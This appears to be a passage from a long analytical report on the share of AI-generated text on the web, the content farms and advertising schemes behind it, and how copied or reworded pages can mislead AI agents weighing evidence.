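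The figure could also depend on which pages count as English. Common Crawl detects both English and another language on a quarter of the eligible pages, perhaps often because of a menu or footer, and 20.2% of these bilingual pages contain AI text. If Pew Research Center's sample included them all, the figure would fall further, to 16.0%.

Error correction may explain part of the gap. With the 72% sensitivity it achieved on older benchmark texts and a false positive rate of 1%, Open Pangram would flag about 12.4% of pages if the true share were 16.0%. Under the model fitted by Visokay and colleagues, however, the detector catches over 90% of AI text on English web pages, so the correction would account for almost none of the gap.

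The expected figure is between 12% and 19%, depending on which of these assumptions hold. Visokay and colleagues give a similar range of 13% to 19% for all English pages without text extraction. They say this range brackets Pew Research Center's 10%, but 10% is below the range, and they don't show how they calculated the range. At least two or three percentage points of the difference from Pew's figure therefore remain unexplained, and possibly as many as nine.

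The remaining difference most likely comes from the text being scored and the cut-off. Common Crawl's plain-text files usually keep menus, footers and lists of links. Open Pangram scores the text as a whole, so a page with a few AI-written paragraphs among a shop's menus might score below 0.2. Pew Research Center's cut-off may also be stricter, which would fit its lower false positive rate on old pages. Running both procedures on the same few thousand pages would show how much each factor contributes, but neither team reports having done so.

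Pew Research Center's sample is the better guide to web addresses chosen at random. An AI agent mostly needs pages with enough text to answer a question, so the sample used by Visokay and colleagues is closer to what it would read, although their estimate depends on a more complicated model.

### Where AI text is most common

Both surveys of existing pages found much more AI text on commercial sites than on government and university sites.

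| Domain ending | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | Pew Research Center, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .net | 20.4% | not reported |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% |

The .gov figures in the right-hand column are based on only 669 pages, about five of which were flagged. Part of the difference between domain endings comes from the kinds of pages they hold. For example, .com has more pages in English, where AI text is more common. When Visokay and colleagues adjusted for language, page length and links, the gap between .com and .gov narrowed from 23.6 points to 18.9. This adjustment relies heavily on the model, because many combinations of these traits are rare on .gov sites.

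English-only pages have almost twice as much AI text as pages with no English, at 32.8% against 17.0%. The gap was less than one percentage point in early 2023. Since January 2025, the English-only share has grown by 10.8 points a year, compared with 4.8 for pages with no English. But the non-English estimate is uncertain, ranging from 13.3% to 18.4% across the model's more plausible variants, while the English one barely changes. Only one detector scored the non-English pages, and more than half of them are in languages that none of the test sets include.

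### Links, and what a search engine might rank

Visokay and colleagues also sorted sites by PageRank, a measure Google's founders devised in the 1990s. A site gets a high score if many other sites link to it, and links from high-scoring sites count for more. The score can be read as the share of time that someone following links at random would spend on the site.

The group with the highest PageRank contains about one in 100,000 sites, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive, Harvard and the Financial Times. AI text appears on 11.6% of this group's pages. The share rises with each lower PageRank group, reaching 27.5% in the lowest, which contains 90% of sites. Differences in language, page length and domain ending explain very little of this increase. A Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville are typical of the two lowest groups.

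These two groups account for 78.8% of the growth in AI text since December 2021, but they also hold 70.5% of the pages. With the mix of sites held constant, the share of AI text still rose faster in the two lowest groups, by 24 percentage points compared with 16 elsewhere.

If a search engine favours well-linked sites, its results should contain less AI text than a random sample of pages. Weighting each published group figure by the group's share of total PageRank, instead of its number of pages, would lower the overall figure from 24% to roughly 16% to 21%. By this estimate, an agent using such a search engine would still encounter a substantial amount of AI text.

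The effect should also vary with the question. Hospitals, health agencies and universities have all written about the symptoms of measles, so a search engine can fill its first page of results with well-linked sites. Very few sites mention the Mill Lane pool, and apart from the council's and the Courier's, they are probably obscure. A search engine can't rank well-linked sites first if none of them has covered the subject, so agents probably encounter the most AI text on local and specialised questions.

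PageRank is a poor guide to individual pages, however. Each page takes the score of its whole site, so a machine-written post on a large publishing platform can fall in the best-linked group. A low score isn't a sign of spam either, since the lowest groups contain many small local businesses. The page-level surveys don't separate these businesses from content farms.

### Machine translation in smaller languages

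Machine translation was filling parts of the web long before ChatGPT. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), Thompson and colleagues studied 6.4 billion sentences from Common Crawl in 90 languages, each matched with at least one translation elsewhere on the web. Of these sentences, 57% existed in three or more languages. Translation quality fell as the number of languages rose, which suggests that software produced most of the translations.

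The study looked only at sentences that had a translation, and most text on the web has none. Its result therefore doesn't show that AI generated 57% of the internet, although people often quote it that way. The study also inferred machine translation from patterns across languages, without establishing how any particular page was produced.

More worryingly, in languages with little text online, these mass translations made up a large part of everything on the web, not just of the translated material. For example, if a content farm translates 10,000 English articles into a language that has only 5,000 web pages, two thirds of the pages in that language will be translations. Adding 10,000 pages to the English web would make no visible difference. The material chosen for translation also tended to be poor. Conversation and opinion made up 40% of sentences that existed in eight or more languages,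 compared with 22.5% of those in only two. The researchers suspected that site owners were translating cheap English articles in bulk to earn advertising money.

The newer surveys can't bring this up to date. The two flow studies and Pew Research Center's survey cover only English. Visokay and colleagues treat every page from before 2022 as human-written, so if Open Pangram flags an old machine translation, their model will generally count it as a false positive. Their figure of 17.0% for pages with no English is also an average over all other languages. Many of those pages are in large languages such as German and Japanese, so the share could be much higher in a language like Wolof or Quechua. The evidence is weakest for these smaller languages, even though an agent that answers in one of them may have few original pages to retrieve.

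### The forecast of 90% by 2026

News stories about AI text often repeat a forecast that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) attributed it to Europol, the European Union's police agency. The figure appeared in Europol's *Facing reality?* (2022), but Europol didn't produce the estimate itself. Harrison's *Experts* quotes the original sentence, which states that "experts estimate" that as much as 90% of online content "may be synthetically generated by 2026" but doesn't name the experts or describe their method.

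The report's subject was deepfakes, which are fabricated images, video and sound, so its forecast wasn't about text. The report defined synthetic media as anything that AI had generated or manipulated. It came out on 28 April 2022, according to eucrim's *Europol Report Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology*, seven months before ChatGPT. None of the surveys of web pages counts images or video, so they can't show whether the forecast was right about those.

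The 90% claim is far too high for written pages. The largest share in any of these surveys is about half, and that applies only to new English articles. If the share of all pages kept growing by 8.1 points a year from its August level, it would be about 27% at the end of 2026 and would not reach 90% until late 2034. If language models kept writing only half of new pages, the share would never reach 90%.

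## How many whole websites are machine-made, and who runs them?

AI-written pages may be scattered across ordinary sites or concentrated on sites that contain little else, and a count of pages doesn't distinguish the two. The researchers He and Govindan looked for sites of the second kind among 117,069 English-language sites that Common Crawl had archived since 2020. They judged 7.3% to be mostly machine-written, and the share was much higher among more recent sites. The true figures are probably higher, because their detector misses text from several of the latest models.

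### Judging a site from 15 pages

Detectors make too many mistakes to identify a machine-made site from a single page. As long as most sites are human-written, even a detector with a low false positive rate can be wrong about many of the pages it flags. But if the same person or model wrote most of a site, correct results should outnumber mistakes once the detector has scored enough of its pages.

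He and Govindan's program samples pages from a site and extracts the main text. It keeps pages with at least 200 tokens of English and drops those that look like lists or menus. It also drops any page that shares more than half its text with other pages on the same site, because repeated text such as a disclaimer doesn't show who wrote the articles. If 15 pages remain, Binoculars scores each one; otherwise the site gets no verdict. The program then summarises the scores as nine percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th in steps of ten. A linear classifier multiplies each percentile by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

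The researchers trained and tested the classifier on 10,000 sites from October 2014 and the 1,172 sites whose text they had replaced with machine writing. In each of 30 trials, they trained it on half the sites and tested it on the other half. In nine trials out of ten, it wrongly flagged at most 0.12% of the human-written sites and missed at most 1.5% of the machine-written ones. With only one page per site, it would have missed 15.2%. One of its few false alarms was a site that hosts the Bible, which language models have largely memorised.

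If the 0.12% rate holds on today's web, only about 130 of the 8,526 flagged sites are mistakes.

### Why the true share is probably higher

The 7.3% is an average over more than six years. Among sites that first appeared in the sample in the second half of 2022, 2.0% were mostly machine-written. The share rose to 25.0% for the first half of 2025 and was 20.9% for early 2026. The 20.9% covers only the 2,839 sites whose earliest sampled page dates from early 2026, although the paper's abstract reads as though it covers all the sites archived that year. Some of the 2,839 may be older sites whose earlier pages weren't sampled.

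The fall since early 2025 is probably due to the detector missing sites made with newer tools. It recognised nearly all of the 45 sites the researchers made with the website builder Wix in April 2025, but none of the 67 they made after Wix overhauled its builder in September 2026. The researchers also built seven sites with each of nine models released in 2026. Every site made with GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or Kimi K3 passed as human-written, as did most of those made with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The detector still caught most sites made with MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

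Pangram's commercial detector would fix much of this. In a small test, it correctly classified all 1,320 pages, half of which were posts from the new Wix sites. But running it on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

The count also leaves out many sites that began using AI partway through, since the program flags a site only when nearly all its pages look machine-written. He and Govindan looked for such changes in 34,172 sites with enough pages from before and after ChatGPT's release. On 14.0% of them, at least three quarters of the later pages scored as more machine-like than at least three quarters of the earlier ones. When the researchers shuffled the dates, only about 1% of sites showed this pattern. One site about employee benefits kept the same author name and subject throughout, but its later posts were shorter and more formulaic.

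He and Govindan call their figures lower bounds, which is fair for the sites they could classify. But it would be a mistake to apply 7.3% to the whole web, because only 9% of the roughly 1.3 million sites they began with had 15 suitable pages of English prose. The page surveys suggest that AI text is less common on short pages and in other languages, so the share may well be lower among the sites they left out.

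### Machine-made sites in Bing's results

Between February and August 2025, He and Govindan searched Bing for 10,000 titles from the how-to site wikiHow. The top 20 results for these searches led to 59,046 sites. The researchers could classify 18,169 of them, and judged 13.6% of those to be mostly machine-written. At least one such site appeared in the top ten results for 43.8% of the searches and in the top 20 for 63.5%.

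Each machine-made site appeared in the results about six times, so 1.5 of the 20 results for an average query came from these sites. If they are spread evenly through the top ten, an agent that reads five results would open at least one machine-made site on about a quarter of how-to questions. The real figure could be higher, because most sites in the results had too few suitable pages to classify.

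Among sites that reached Bing's top 20 results, the machine-made ones ranked almost as high as the others, with a median position of 12.0 against 11.0. Any machine-made sites that Bing ranked lower or left out of its index would be missing from the data, so the actual ranking penalty could be larger. The researchers did not test Google.

### Plumbers as well as content farms

He and Govindan had a language model sort 10,070 machine-made sites and 13,851 others by purpose, combining the sites from Common Crawl and Bing. Their counts give these shares:

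| Type of site | Machine-made sites | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Service businesses | 35.5% | 29.0% |
| News, blogs and other editorial sites | 29.1% | 23.0% |
| Online shops | 14.2% | 9.7% |
| Affiliate sites | 9.8% | 6.4% |
| Software services | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Personal sites and organisations | 2.3% | 20.3% |
| Other | 5.7% | 8.4% |

The largest group is service businesses, such as plumbers, heating contractors and clinics. Such a business may be real and use a model to write the articles that bring in customers. Content farms would mostly fall among the editorial and affiliate sites, which together make up about 39% of machine-made sites. A filter that blocked every machine-made site would also block many real businesses, whose own sites may be the best source for their prices or opening hours.

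Personal sites are rarely machine-made. Their owners usually have no financial reason to publish in bulk, and may care more about their reputation.

### How the sites make money

Display ads pay the owner when a visitor loads a page, and affiliate links pay a commission when the visitor buys something. Machine-made sites use Google's AdSense, a common choice for small sites, more often than other sites do (16.9% against 12.1%). They are less likely to use newsletter tools or to ask for subscriptions or donations (3.1% against 8.6%). He and Govindan conclude that these sites tend to make money from one-off visits rather than regular readers.

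Code left exposed on one network of sites shows how little a page has to earn to cover its cost. Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), in *DV Exclusive*, describe more than 200 lifestyle sites with a single operator, which they call AutoBait. They work for DoubleVerify, an advertising measurement company that sells a filter against such sites. The operator instructed a language model to write slideshow articles, put the most shocking slides first, and work fear or anger into every paragraph. An image model then made pictures meant to look like casual phone photos. Each slide cost 4 cents, apparently for the picture, and the longest articles had 56 slides, so a page cost at most about $2.24.

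Each slide could carry eight advertisements. If the owner earned $1 for every thousand advertisements shown (an invented rate), someone who clicked through all 56 slides would bring in about 45 cents, and five such readers would pay for the page. The advertisements also refreshed every few seconds, so the page would cover its cost sooner. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) notes that some networks of this kind exist instead to trick visitors into handing over personal data and payments.

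Some sites earn money without showing advertisements. He and Govindan found 32 identical-looking sites that had generic articles on subjects such as jewellery and science, but no advertisements or affiliate links. All 32 linked to sites in SAPE, a Russian network whose customers pay for links to raise their search rankings. The Best Spinner served the same trade, but the articles now read well enough that a visitor wouldn't notice they are machine-made.

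Old web addresses are useful for the same reason, because other sites may still link to them. Of the 2,470 machine-made sites in Bing's results, about two thirds had pages in the Internet Archive from before 2023. A third of these older sites had been empty, parked or inactive before ChatGPT's release, compared with about 6% of older sites that were not machine-made. CGS.org, once the home of the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies, later carried posts about weather and tattoos. *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*, from the Online Journalism Awards, describes WIRED reporting on an entrepreneur in Serbia who runs more than 2,000 such sites, including one at the former address of the Hong Kong newspaper Apple Daily.

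An owner who has automated one site can easily add more. Researchers He and Govindan traced common owners through AdSense payment codes and affiliate tags, and found that machine-made sites with AdSense shared a code about twice as often as others (17.3% against 8.8%). The largest group had 18 sites and over 290,000 posts in total. Each site covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. These would look like 18 separate publications to an agent comparing sources. Shared codes probably reveal only some of the networks, since an owner can open several accounts or use no advertising.

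Agents may change which of these businesses pays best. An agent that reads only the extracted text doesn't see advertisements, so its visit earns the owner little unless its answer sends a person to the page. But a recommendation for a product or company can still reach the user through the answer. Some French publishers already sell generative engine optimisation (GEO), the service of influencing AI answers.

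### How much advertising money reaches them

Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*, report that advertising requests from low-quality machine-made pages ("AI slop") rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. DoubleVerify supplied the figures without a method or error rate. A page sends a request when it has an advertising space to fill, so the number of requests is not the number of visitors, and a request may not lead to a paid advertisement. The total can rise because there are more pages, more visitors or more spaces on each page. It can also rise because DoubleVerify has become better at finding sites that already existed, which is a serious possibility because the company was building a filter for them at the time.

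TAG (2026), an advertising industry group that fights fraud, documents its estimate better. With the Association of National Advertisers, it analysed automated ad purchases on the open web in the first quarter of 2026. AI slop received 1.3% to 2.4% of the money. The lower figure comes from judging individual pages, with people checking the flagged ones, and the higher one from classifying whole domains. The definition requires low-value, mass-produced content with little human input, so it leaves out most of the plumbers and clinics. AI slop's share of spending ranged from 0.11% to 13.84% across advertisers.

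The usual quality checks did not catch these sites. Their ads were slightly more likely to be visible on screen than ads on other sites and had less fraudulent traffic, so advertisers paid more for them: $7.08 per thousand verified views, compared with $6.15 elsewhere. The checks test whether a person could see the ad, and a machine-made page with a clean template passes easily.

Two figures in the analysis are hard to reconcile. TAG found that 88% of the slop was on "made-for-advertising" sites, which exist mainly to show advertisements. But those sites received only 1.1% of spending in the same quarter, up from between 0.4% and 0.6% in 2025, according to PPC Land's *AI slop wins premium grades 70% of the time*. Even with the lower slop estimate, 88% comes to 1.14% of spending, which is more than the total for all made-for-advertising sites, including any written by people. The two figures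 probably rest on different lists of sites or different samples of spending.

### Counting fake news sites

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, has counted machine-made news sites since 2023. It found 49 in its first count that May and 150 soon afterwards. By March 2026 the total was 3,006.

NewsGuard has published two slightly different sets of criteria for its list. NewsGuard (2026) gives three: AI produced a substantial portion of the content, the site doesn't clearly disclose this, and an average reader would assume that people wrote it. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, adds a fourth criterion, which is strong evidence that the site publishes without significant human oversight, such as chatbot error messages left in articles. Under either set, a newspaper that uses AI openly is not listed. Pangram's software identifies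 candidate sites, and analysts then remove false positives.

*He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026), published in July, gives a later count of 3,749. That is an increase of about 185 sites a month since March, well below the 300 to 500 a month that NewsGuard gave as the current growth rate. The count may already have been a few weeks old, or NewsGuard may add sites more slowly than it finds them.

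NewsGuard counts only the sites it has found, so its total can't show what percentage of all news sites are AI-generated. The total is also far from complete. It covers 16 languages, but the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach, whom Jordaan writes about, has identified 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French alone. Manach had counted about 75 in May 2024 and more than 4,000 by July 2025, when Waugh (2025) reported on his work in *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms*.

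To identify AI-generated sites, Manach checks how many articles an author publishes in a day, whether the author exists, who owns the site, and which other sites share its advertising code. Manach doesn't use AI detectors, because they make too many errors. Unlike much of the other evidence, these checks don't depend on Pangram, and they should keep working when a new model comes out. But they rely on one investigator's judgement, and their error rate hasn't been measured.

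Fewer than 300 operators, mostly individuals or very small companies, launched more than 75% of the sites. About 100 of them run networks of more than 20 news sites. Many began as specialists in search engine optimisation, which means getting pages to rank well, and their main target was Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles on phones. Manach told Jordaan that two operators had earned more than $2 million in three months from one English-language site. Few will do as well, but such earnings help explain why people keep starting these sites. Because there are so few operators, a search engine could remove a large part of the supply by blocking whole networks instead of single sites, at least until the owners registered new domain names.

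Some networks have political aims. NewsGuard links 358 of the 3,006 sites it tracks to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation whose sites imitate local newspapers in the United States and Europe.

### Brown Brothers Media

An owner can also buy a site that already has readers and a good name. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026), published by the technology news site Futurism, investigates one such buyer, Brown Brothers Media. Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown run the company, which dates from the early 2020s. The brothers created most of its first sites, such as Ideapod and Hack Spirit (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media*). They are Australian but set up in Vietnam, where costs were lower, and paid freelancers in Southeast Asia to write cheap articles. Former insiders told Futurism that the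 company dismissed a large proportion of its writers in 2024 as it adopted AI.

The company bought a growing number of established titles as it automated further, including Space Daily, the technology site Silicon Canals and the food and lifestyle site VegOut. By Futurism's count, the network published many thousands of AI-generated articles a month. In 2025 the company claimed more than 50 million page views a month, a figure outsiders can't easily verify. VegOut's founder, Maggie Ortlieb, had run the site for about ten years before selling it. A.V. Club's *Read This* quotes her complaint that the new owners made it "just another AI-written content website".

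Futurism's reporters found plagiarised text, fabricated reporting, and invented authors with false credentials as journalists or experts. The company admitted to using AI assistance to varying degrees, but the reporters concluded that AI alone had written much of the content. The sites also published many slight variations on the same story, often under long, emotional headlines. These stories frequently filled the top of Google News' personalised page.

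A news site that is sold keeps its name, its archive and the links it received when people wrote its articles. Ranking signals that measure past reputation can therefore keep favouring it after its reporters have left, and so can an agent that recognises the name from its training data. A model trained before Space Daily was sold will not have information about the sale unless it searches for it.

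Brown Brothers Media is not the only case. Columbia Journalism Review's *When the pink slime researchers become the pink slime* found that the website of the Indian Defence Review, once a peer-reviewed military journal, now carries articles about signs of Atlantis and how to clean windows. The site shares characteristics with many sites that the researchers traced to an Algerian search optimisation company.

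Futurism spent months investigating this one company, which began deleting large amounts of content when Futurism asked questions. Google gave the reporters only a general comment and seemed to take no lasting action at first, but that appeared to change after the story was published. By 30 September the network had stopped publishing, at least temporarily, according to *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026).

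### The missing figure for copied sites

The share of websites that mainly copy or reword other sites is much less certain than the share that are machine-written. He and Govindan's method can't estimate the first share because their program looks for repeated text only within a site. If a site copied every report from the Calderwick Courier word for word, the program would probably classify it as human-written.

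The program may also miss many reworded sites. To check that it would not flag people who use AI to polish their own writing, the researchers had models rewrite the text of 328 human-written sites. The program flagged at most three of these sites in any trial. A content farm that runs someone else's articles through a model does much the same thing, so the program could miss its sites too. The 7.3% may therefore include few spun sites, which would be another reason it understates the share of machine-made sites.

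Manach and a group of students produced one of the few figures available. They found that at least 25% of the roughly 75 AI-generated news sites on the list in May 2024 consisted of plagiarised articles. That is only about 19 sites, and the list grew out of Google Alerts rather than a random sample. The figure applies only to machine-made news sites, not to news sites in general. The list has since grown 200-fold, and its early members may not be typical of the rest.

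More than 40 French media organisations took legal action against a single site that was plagiarising some 6,000 articles a day, more than all of Demand Media's freelancers used to write. Digiday's *‘We're seeing an immense uplift in the scale’* reports DoubleVerify's finding that a network called Synthetic Echo filled its sites with AI-generated content scraped from elsewhere. The network also copied publishers' ads.txt files, the public lists of companies allowed to sell a site's advertising space, to divert their revenue.

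A proper survey would have to compare a random sample of sites with the pages they might have copied. Finding word-for-word copies now takes little computing, but a survey that counted only matching text would miss many of the French sites, which translated articles from outlets such as Politico and Euronews or had a model paraphrase them to avoid duplicate checks.

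## Are these pages less accurate, and do copies matter when they are true?

AI-written and copied pages can mislead an AI agent in three ways. They can contain false statements. They can cover a subject so similarly that the agent misses other facts and opinions. Even when they are accurate, they can make a claim look better supported than it is, because one source can look like several that agree. In one direct comparison, AI-written news articles had errors far more often than human-written ones, but no study has shown that the web as a whole is becoming less accurate.

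### Six tests of new web pages

Dolezal and colleagues, who estimated that about 35% of new pages involved AI by mid-2025, also tested six beliefs about the effects of AI text. They took 33 monthly samples of new pages, measured a property such as tone in each, and checked whether it rose or fell with the level of AI text that month. They also surveyed about 300 US adults, who rated each belief.

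| Belief about the spread of AI text | What the researchers measured | Correlation with AI text | p-value | Adults who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas shrinks | Average similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 | 60.9% |
| Factual errors become more common | Share of checked claims that evidence contradicted | −0.19 | 0.27 | 75.1% |
| Writing becomes more cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 | 72.0% |
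| Pages link to fewer outside sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 | 69.9% |
| Pages get longer and say less | How far software can compress the text | −0.02 | 0.89 | 60.7% |
| Writing styles become more alike | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 | 83.0% |

The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two things were unrelated. Only the results for meaning and tone fall below 0.05, the researchers' threshold for significance. Some of the other measures are crude. For instance, overlap in three-character sequences depends on a page's subject as well as its style.

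AI pages were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than other pages were, but the absolute difference is small. Average similarity was 0.070 for AI pages and 0.053 for the rest, on a scale that runs up to 1. The difference in tone was much larger. AI pages had an average positivity score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for the rest.

These results don't prove that AI text caused either change. Its share rose over the period, so anything else that rose between 2022 and 2025 would also correlate with it. The type of site also affects tone, because machine-made sites include more shops and service businesses than other sites do, and business sites tend to sound cheerful whoever writes them. The finding on tone has some support from an experiment that compared articles on the same news topics. In *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information*,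 Johansen and Baumann (2025) had three language models rewrite Danish news articles, and all three wrote slightly more positively than journalists had.

### What the fact-check could have detected

Three quarters of the adults surveyed believed that errors were becoming more common, but that figure may be a misprint, because the paper's percentages for this question add up to 110%. The researchers' own test found no significant link. A language model extracted up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 paid annotators looked for evidence for or against the claims in five articles each. The test therefore covered at most 250 articles over 33 months, or fewer than eight articles and 38 claims a month.

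Suppose 5% of claims on human-written pages are false and the rate on AI pages is twice as high. As the AI share rose from zero to 35%, the overall error rate would rise from 5% to 6.75%. The annotators would go from finding about two false claims a month to between two and three, and chance alone would often move the count by more than that. A test this small would detect a doubled error rate on AI pages only about one time in eight, though it would probably have detected a rate eight times as high.

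The test also counted a claim as an error only if an annotator found evidence against it. If a content farm invents a detail about a little-known business, an annotator will probably find no evidence either way. The study is therefore good evidence against an enormous increase in false statements, but it can't rule out a moderate one. It would have been more informative to compare the error rates of AI and human pages directly, as the researchers did for meaning and tone.

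### Direct comparisons of accuracy

False stories on content farms are easy to find. In October 2025 a content farm called News 24 reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to drop its Super Bowl sponsorship if the rapper Bad Bunny performed at half-time, but Coca-Cola doesn't sponsor the Super Bowl. Another site, CitizenWatchReport, claimed that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine, and Russian state media repeated the claim. NewsGuard, which publicised both cases, sells data about such sites and has reason to choose striking examples, so these cases don't show how often content farms publish false stories.

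*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. It found at least one factual error in 41 of the articles labelled AI-generated and five of those labelled human-written. One newspaper's account of its own history said it printed five days a week, when it prints twice a week. Another article quoted an official in words that don't appear in the meeting transcript.

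Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, but AI may not explain all of it. The researchers didn't match the articles by subject. AI writing is also more common at smaller newspapers, which may have fewer editors to catch errors in any article.

AI text can also be more accurate than human text. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of scientific papers and found an average of 0.32 false claims per human review and 0.03 to 0.17 per AI review, depending on the model. This may be because the models made safer, more superficial comments. They also had a paper to work from, whereas a content farm may ask a model to write from memory.

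### What rewording keeps and loses

Models mostly keep a source's facts when instructed to. In *SlopShape* (2026), models reworded 1,450 AI-written blog posts. On average, 73% of a post's 13-word sequences disappeared, yet 98.2% of the final versions kept every claim. *CHASE* (2026) audited pages that a model had rewritten to improve their ranking. Of these, 93.0% passed every check, 3.4% contained invented facts, about 2% had lost citations, and about 2% had lost quotations. Errors can accumulate if sites rewrite one another's pages. If each of ten successive rewrites had an independent 3.4% chance of adding an invented fact, about 29% of the final pages would contain at least one.

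Summaries are less faithful to their sources. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that the source article supported 82.8% of the sentences in AI summaries and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something the article neither supported nor contradicted.

Johansen and Baumann made the fairest comparison with people. They gave the model DeepSeek-V3.2 the same news agency articles that Danish journalists had adapted, and told it which outlet to write for. Across 1,700 articles, the model left out 25.4% of the named entities, such as people, places and organisations, while the journalists left out 11.8%. The gap was much smaller for numbers, of which the model left out 14.8% and the journalists 11.3%. Leaving out a name removes something a reader could use to check the claim, though it isn't an error. The model was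 also told to restructure the text, which the journalists may not have been trying to do.

The worry about lost variety held in only part of the experiment. Rewriting single articles made the coverage more alike where outlets had relied less on the agency, but more varied in meaning where many outlets had run the same agency copy. The conditions that added the most variety also tended to drop the most names and numbers, so more variety did not mean more information.

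Rewording can also change how certain a claim sounds. If the Courier reports that the council hopes to reopen the pool in mid-June, a rewrite may state that it will. Kwon (2026) calls this kind of change "factwashing" in *FACTWASH*, a study of the notes that AI agents store for later use. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that AI news rewrites distorted the certainty of scientific claims in 44% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. The rate in human-written science news was 23.9%, though the people and the models did not start from the same claims.

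### Five pages, one source

Suppose an agent is checking a claim whose odds of being true are 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. It finds pages that each favour the claim 3 to 1, meaning that such a page is three times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. If the authors gathered their information separately, each page multiplies the odds by three:

odds after n pages = prior odds × 3ⁿ

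Five independent pages raise the odds to 1/10 × 243, or 24.3 to 1, which is a probability of about 96%.

Now suppose that four of the five pages are copies of the fifth. The copying software would have reproduced the claim whether it was true or false, so each copy multiplies the odds by 1, and they stay at 3 to 10, a probability of about 23%. An agent that counted all five pages as separate evidence would be 96% sure of the claim. It would expect four in 100 such claims to be false, when the actual number would be about 77.

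Many real cases fall in between. Two reporters may write separate stories but rely on the same council official, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for this. If the sources' errors follow a normal distribution with equal variance and have a correlation of ρ, k sources are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

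independent ones. Applied to the same example, it gives these approximate probabilities:

| Agreeing pages | Independent | Errors correlated at 0.5 | Copies of one page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 47% | 30% | 23% |
| 3 | 73% | 34% | 23% |
| 5 | 96% | 38% | 23% |

At a correlation of 0.5, no number of pages is worth more than two independent ones, so the probability never gets past about 47%.

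AI-written pages can share errors without copying each other, because their owners may have used the same model or similar ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors among ten models judging answers. The errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. If the same were true of web pages, five of them would raise the probability in the example to about 66%, not 96%.

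An agent that follows the majority can also choose copies over their source. If five sites repeat the claim that the Mill Lane pool is closed "until further notice", the agent will prefer it to the Courier's "until mid-June". But the rewrite's only source was the Courier, so it deserves no weight against the original report.

### Do models recognise copies?

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed four models false claims about invented people, supported by reports from invented news outlets. The models had no other way to check the claims, and accepted true ones about as often. This was the share of false claims they accepted:

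| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three differently worded reports | Three identical copies with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Copies strongly swayed the two small models. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave identical copies little extra weight but accepted every claim that came in three different wordings, which is what a network of spun pages supplies. With the note, it rejected every claim, including the true ones, although three copies of a report are still as much evidence as one.

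Other studies of repetition have conflicting results. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models heavily discount exact repeats, but *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that a repeated assertion can sway a model as much as several distinct speakers can.

All four models in the table are now old. Shao and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on puzzles that specified how reliable the reports were and how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. When reports from the same source erred independently, both models' answers were almost exactly right. Telling the models to count each source only once raised their typical error to about 21 percentage points, because they then ignored real evidence. Current models can evidently do the arithmetic, but agents reading web pages are rarely told how much one page depends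 on another.

An agent therefore has to identify copies itself, and counting reports gives badly wrong results if it can't. Metales and colleagues simulated a stream of news in which each true claim had one to three independent sources and each lie had one source and ten copies. Accepting any claim after three reports let in every lie but only a quarter of the true claims. Requiring two separate sources, with a text-matching program to spot copies, still let in 57% of the lies. The program recognised 92% of lightly edited copies, but a single missed copy counted as a second source, and the chance of missing at least one of ten was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%.

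The text-matching program recognised none of the 600 rewrites that three language models produced. Comparing names, dates, numbers and quotations caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But in real news coverage, this method caught just 17% of the articles that shared a source, because journalists usually add details of their own. When one model added invented details to its rewrites, the detection rate also fell, from 91% to 74%.

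### Reworded pages that are worth reading

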